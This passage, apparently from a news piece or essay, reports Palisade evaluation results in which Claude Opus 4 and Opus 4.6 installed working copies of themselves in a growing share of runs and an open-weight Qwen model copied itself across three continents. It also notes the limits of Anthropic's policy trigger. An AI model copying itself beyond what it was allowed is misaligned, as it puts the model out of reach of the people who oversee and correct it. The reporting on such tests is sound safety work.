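Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, installed a working copy in 6 percent of Palisade's runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81 percent. Even Anthropic's original trigger would have covered only part of the risk, because it applied only to Anthropic's own models. It would not have covered Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across three continents and which anyone could already download.
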